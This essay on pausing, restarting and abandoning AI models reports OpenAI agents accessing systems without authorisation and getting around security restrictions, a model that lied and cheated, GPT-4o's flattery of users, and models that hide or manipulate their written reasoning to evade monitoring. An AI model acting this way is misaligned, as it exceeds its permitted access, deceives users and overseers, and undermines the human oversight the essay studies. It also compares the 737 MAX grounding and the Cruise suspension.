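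Reports of further incidents are only partly evidence that the pauses failed, because some of the incidents happened before the first pause. On 18 June, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing old records and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company has since notified dozens of organisations about its agents' behaviour and expects its review to last several months. The incident on 20 September is stronger evidence of failure because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

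The pauses did little to slow OpenAI's releases. Besides GPT-6 Astra, the company launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That isn't a failure if the safeguards were ready, but Pachocki wrote the same month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (reported in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

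Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but criticised them as "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Adler wants pauses that people can predict and verify, and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

The criticism is largely fair. Of the eight stops in the table, only OpenAI's response to Astra clearly followed from a capability threshold it had already published. In the other cases, outsiders could not have predicted what would stop or for how long. But nobody could have written precise rules for all of these incidents, and a company that stops for an unforeseen reason does better than one that waits for a rule. After each improvised pause, the company can turn what it learned into a threshold for future pauses, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule.

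### Restart on evidence, not on a date

A pause that ends on a fixed date is easy to plan for and check, but it may end before the repair is finished. Suppose a repair is equally likely to take four, eight or 16 weeks. A developer that restarts after eight weeks has a one-in-three chance of restarting with the fault still there, and a one-in-three chance of waiting four weeks longer than necessary. If it instead restarts when tests show that the repair works, it waits 9.3 weeks on average, only about nine days longer, and never restarts too early as long as the tests are reliable.

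Regulators followed the second approach with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. After the first crash, the US regulator, the FAA, warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA's analysis suggested that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after the second crash and after regulators in China and Europe had done so.

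Boeing repeatedly predicted that the aircraft would return to service in 2019. But in June, government pilots testing the new software in a simulator found a separate fault in the flight computer that could also push the nose down. Later reviews found wiring that might short-circuit. If the FAA had set a return date a few months ahead, passengers could have flown on an aircraft with both problems. In December, the head of the FAA told Boeing that its schedule was unrealistic.

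The FAA lifted the grounding of the 737 MAX in November 2020, after 20 months. The agency required software that compared two sensors, new wiring, simulator training for pilots and a test flight for every stored aircraft. FAA pilots flew the repaired aircraft, and regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil did their own reviews. The changes addressed the fault that had caused the crashes, but not all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had failed to refit its bolts.

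Investigators could trace the crashes to a particular piece of software and a particular sensor, whereas AI developers often can't say which part of a model's training caused a behaviour. But developers can still copy the separation between the company that repairs the system and the people who decide whether the repair is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a volunteer fell ill and a company paused its trial, an independent board investigated and advised whether to restart, stay stopped or resume slowly with more tests. Regulators then reviewed the advice.

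Anthropic's delay depends on both a date and evidence, since it lasts until at least January and the company may extend it. Its 14-day wait depends only on the calendar. That suits routine study of each new model, but the wait should run longer if researchers find something worrying on day 13. OpenAI's September conditions were based on evidence, but OpenAI alone judged whether it had met them.

A developer could set a minimum length for the pause, name the tests the system must pass, and have someone outside the project approve the restart. It should also set a later date for deciding whether to abandon the project, because otherwise the pause could continue without anyone making that decision.

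### A quick rollback: GPT-4o in April 2025

When a good earlier version is available and few people have come to depend on the new one, a developer can act first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI did this with an overly flattering update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025. Users complained that the model praised terrible ideas and encouraged harmful decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

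OpenAI could restore the previous version without knowing exactly what had gone wrong, because that version had worked acceptably for millions of people. It published its explanation afterwards. Among other changes, it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably rewarded agreeable answers.

OpenAI could have avoided the release. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked the update. It has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when it can't measure them precisely. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it has acted on this promise at least once.

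### A pause that became abandonment: Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, found it much harder to resume service. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, and Cruise halted all its driverless services in the United States two days later.

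Cruise had a software fix within weeks and recalled 950 cars to install it. But California's regulators said the company had at first failed to tell them that the car had dragged the woman. The chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024, it began driving again in a few cities with people behind the wheel.

General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. By then, Waymo, Google's sister company, was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

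Cruise had repaired the fault, but it had lost the regulators' trust and more than a year of progress, and its owner no longer wanted to pay to recover them. An AI developer that hides part of an incident may be unable to resume even after a successful repair. The case also gives managers a reason to fear pausing, since a competitor may take the market in the meantime. That fear is more reasonable for a long suspension than for a pause of a few weeks, and Cruise's suspension might have been much shorter if the company had been open from the start.

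### When a pause should become permanent

A developer should consider abandonment if it can't find the cause of a failure. Without knowing the cause, it can't tell whether a repair has removed the fault or only the symptom. OpenAI abandoned the model from the September incident. Training had already correctly penalised the behaviour but hadn't prevented it, so more training of the same kind would have been a poor basis for trusting the model. OpenAI planned to start a new run with additional alignment measures instead.

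An unexplained fault does not have to end a project if the developer can go back to a version that never had it, as with GPT-4o. The case for abandoning the project is much stronger when every available version may share the fault, or when the next failure could be irreversible.

Even if the developer thinks it knows the cause, it may have no way to test the repair. Developers often check a model's intentions by reading its written reasoning, but Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI could rely on this less and less. Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, and can complete some complex tasks without writing any. If a model that has learned to hide its fault would do as well on a test as a repaired model, passing that test is no reason to restart. The developer can keep the model isolated while researchers look for a better test, but it should set a deadline.

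An abandoned model still needs secure handling. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying the model and its data as one way to retire it. That prevents theft, but it also destroys evidence that could explain the failure. One compromise is to keep an encrypted copy offline for a fixed period and give only investigators access.

A failure that returns after a repair is a further sign that the pause should become permanent. Suppose a developer is 80% confident in its repair, and the chance of a similar incident in the next month is 10% if the repair worked and 60% if it didn't. One new incident raises the chance that the repair failed from 20% to 60%, and a second raises it to 90%.

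The developer has to decide beforehand what counts as the same failure. If it compares only the technical routes, almost every incident will seem new, because engineers will have closed the previous route. It is more useful to ask whether the model behaved in a similar way. The agents in July and the agent in September got out in different ways, but all of them treated a security restriction as an obstacle to get around. So far, OpenAI has responded by abandoning individual models and continuing to build new ones. If new models trained with the additional measures keep getting around their restrictions, the fault probably lies in how OpenAI trains them, and the company will have to abandon the training method as well as the model.
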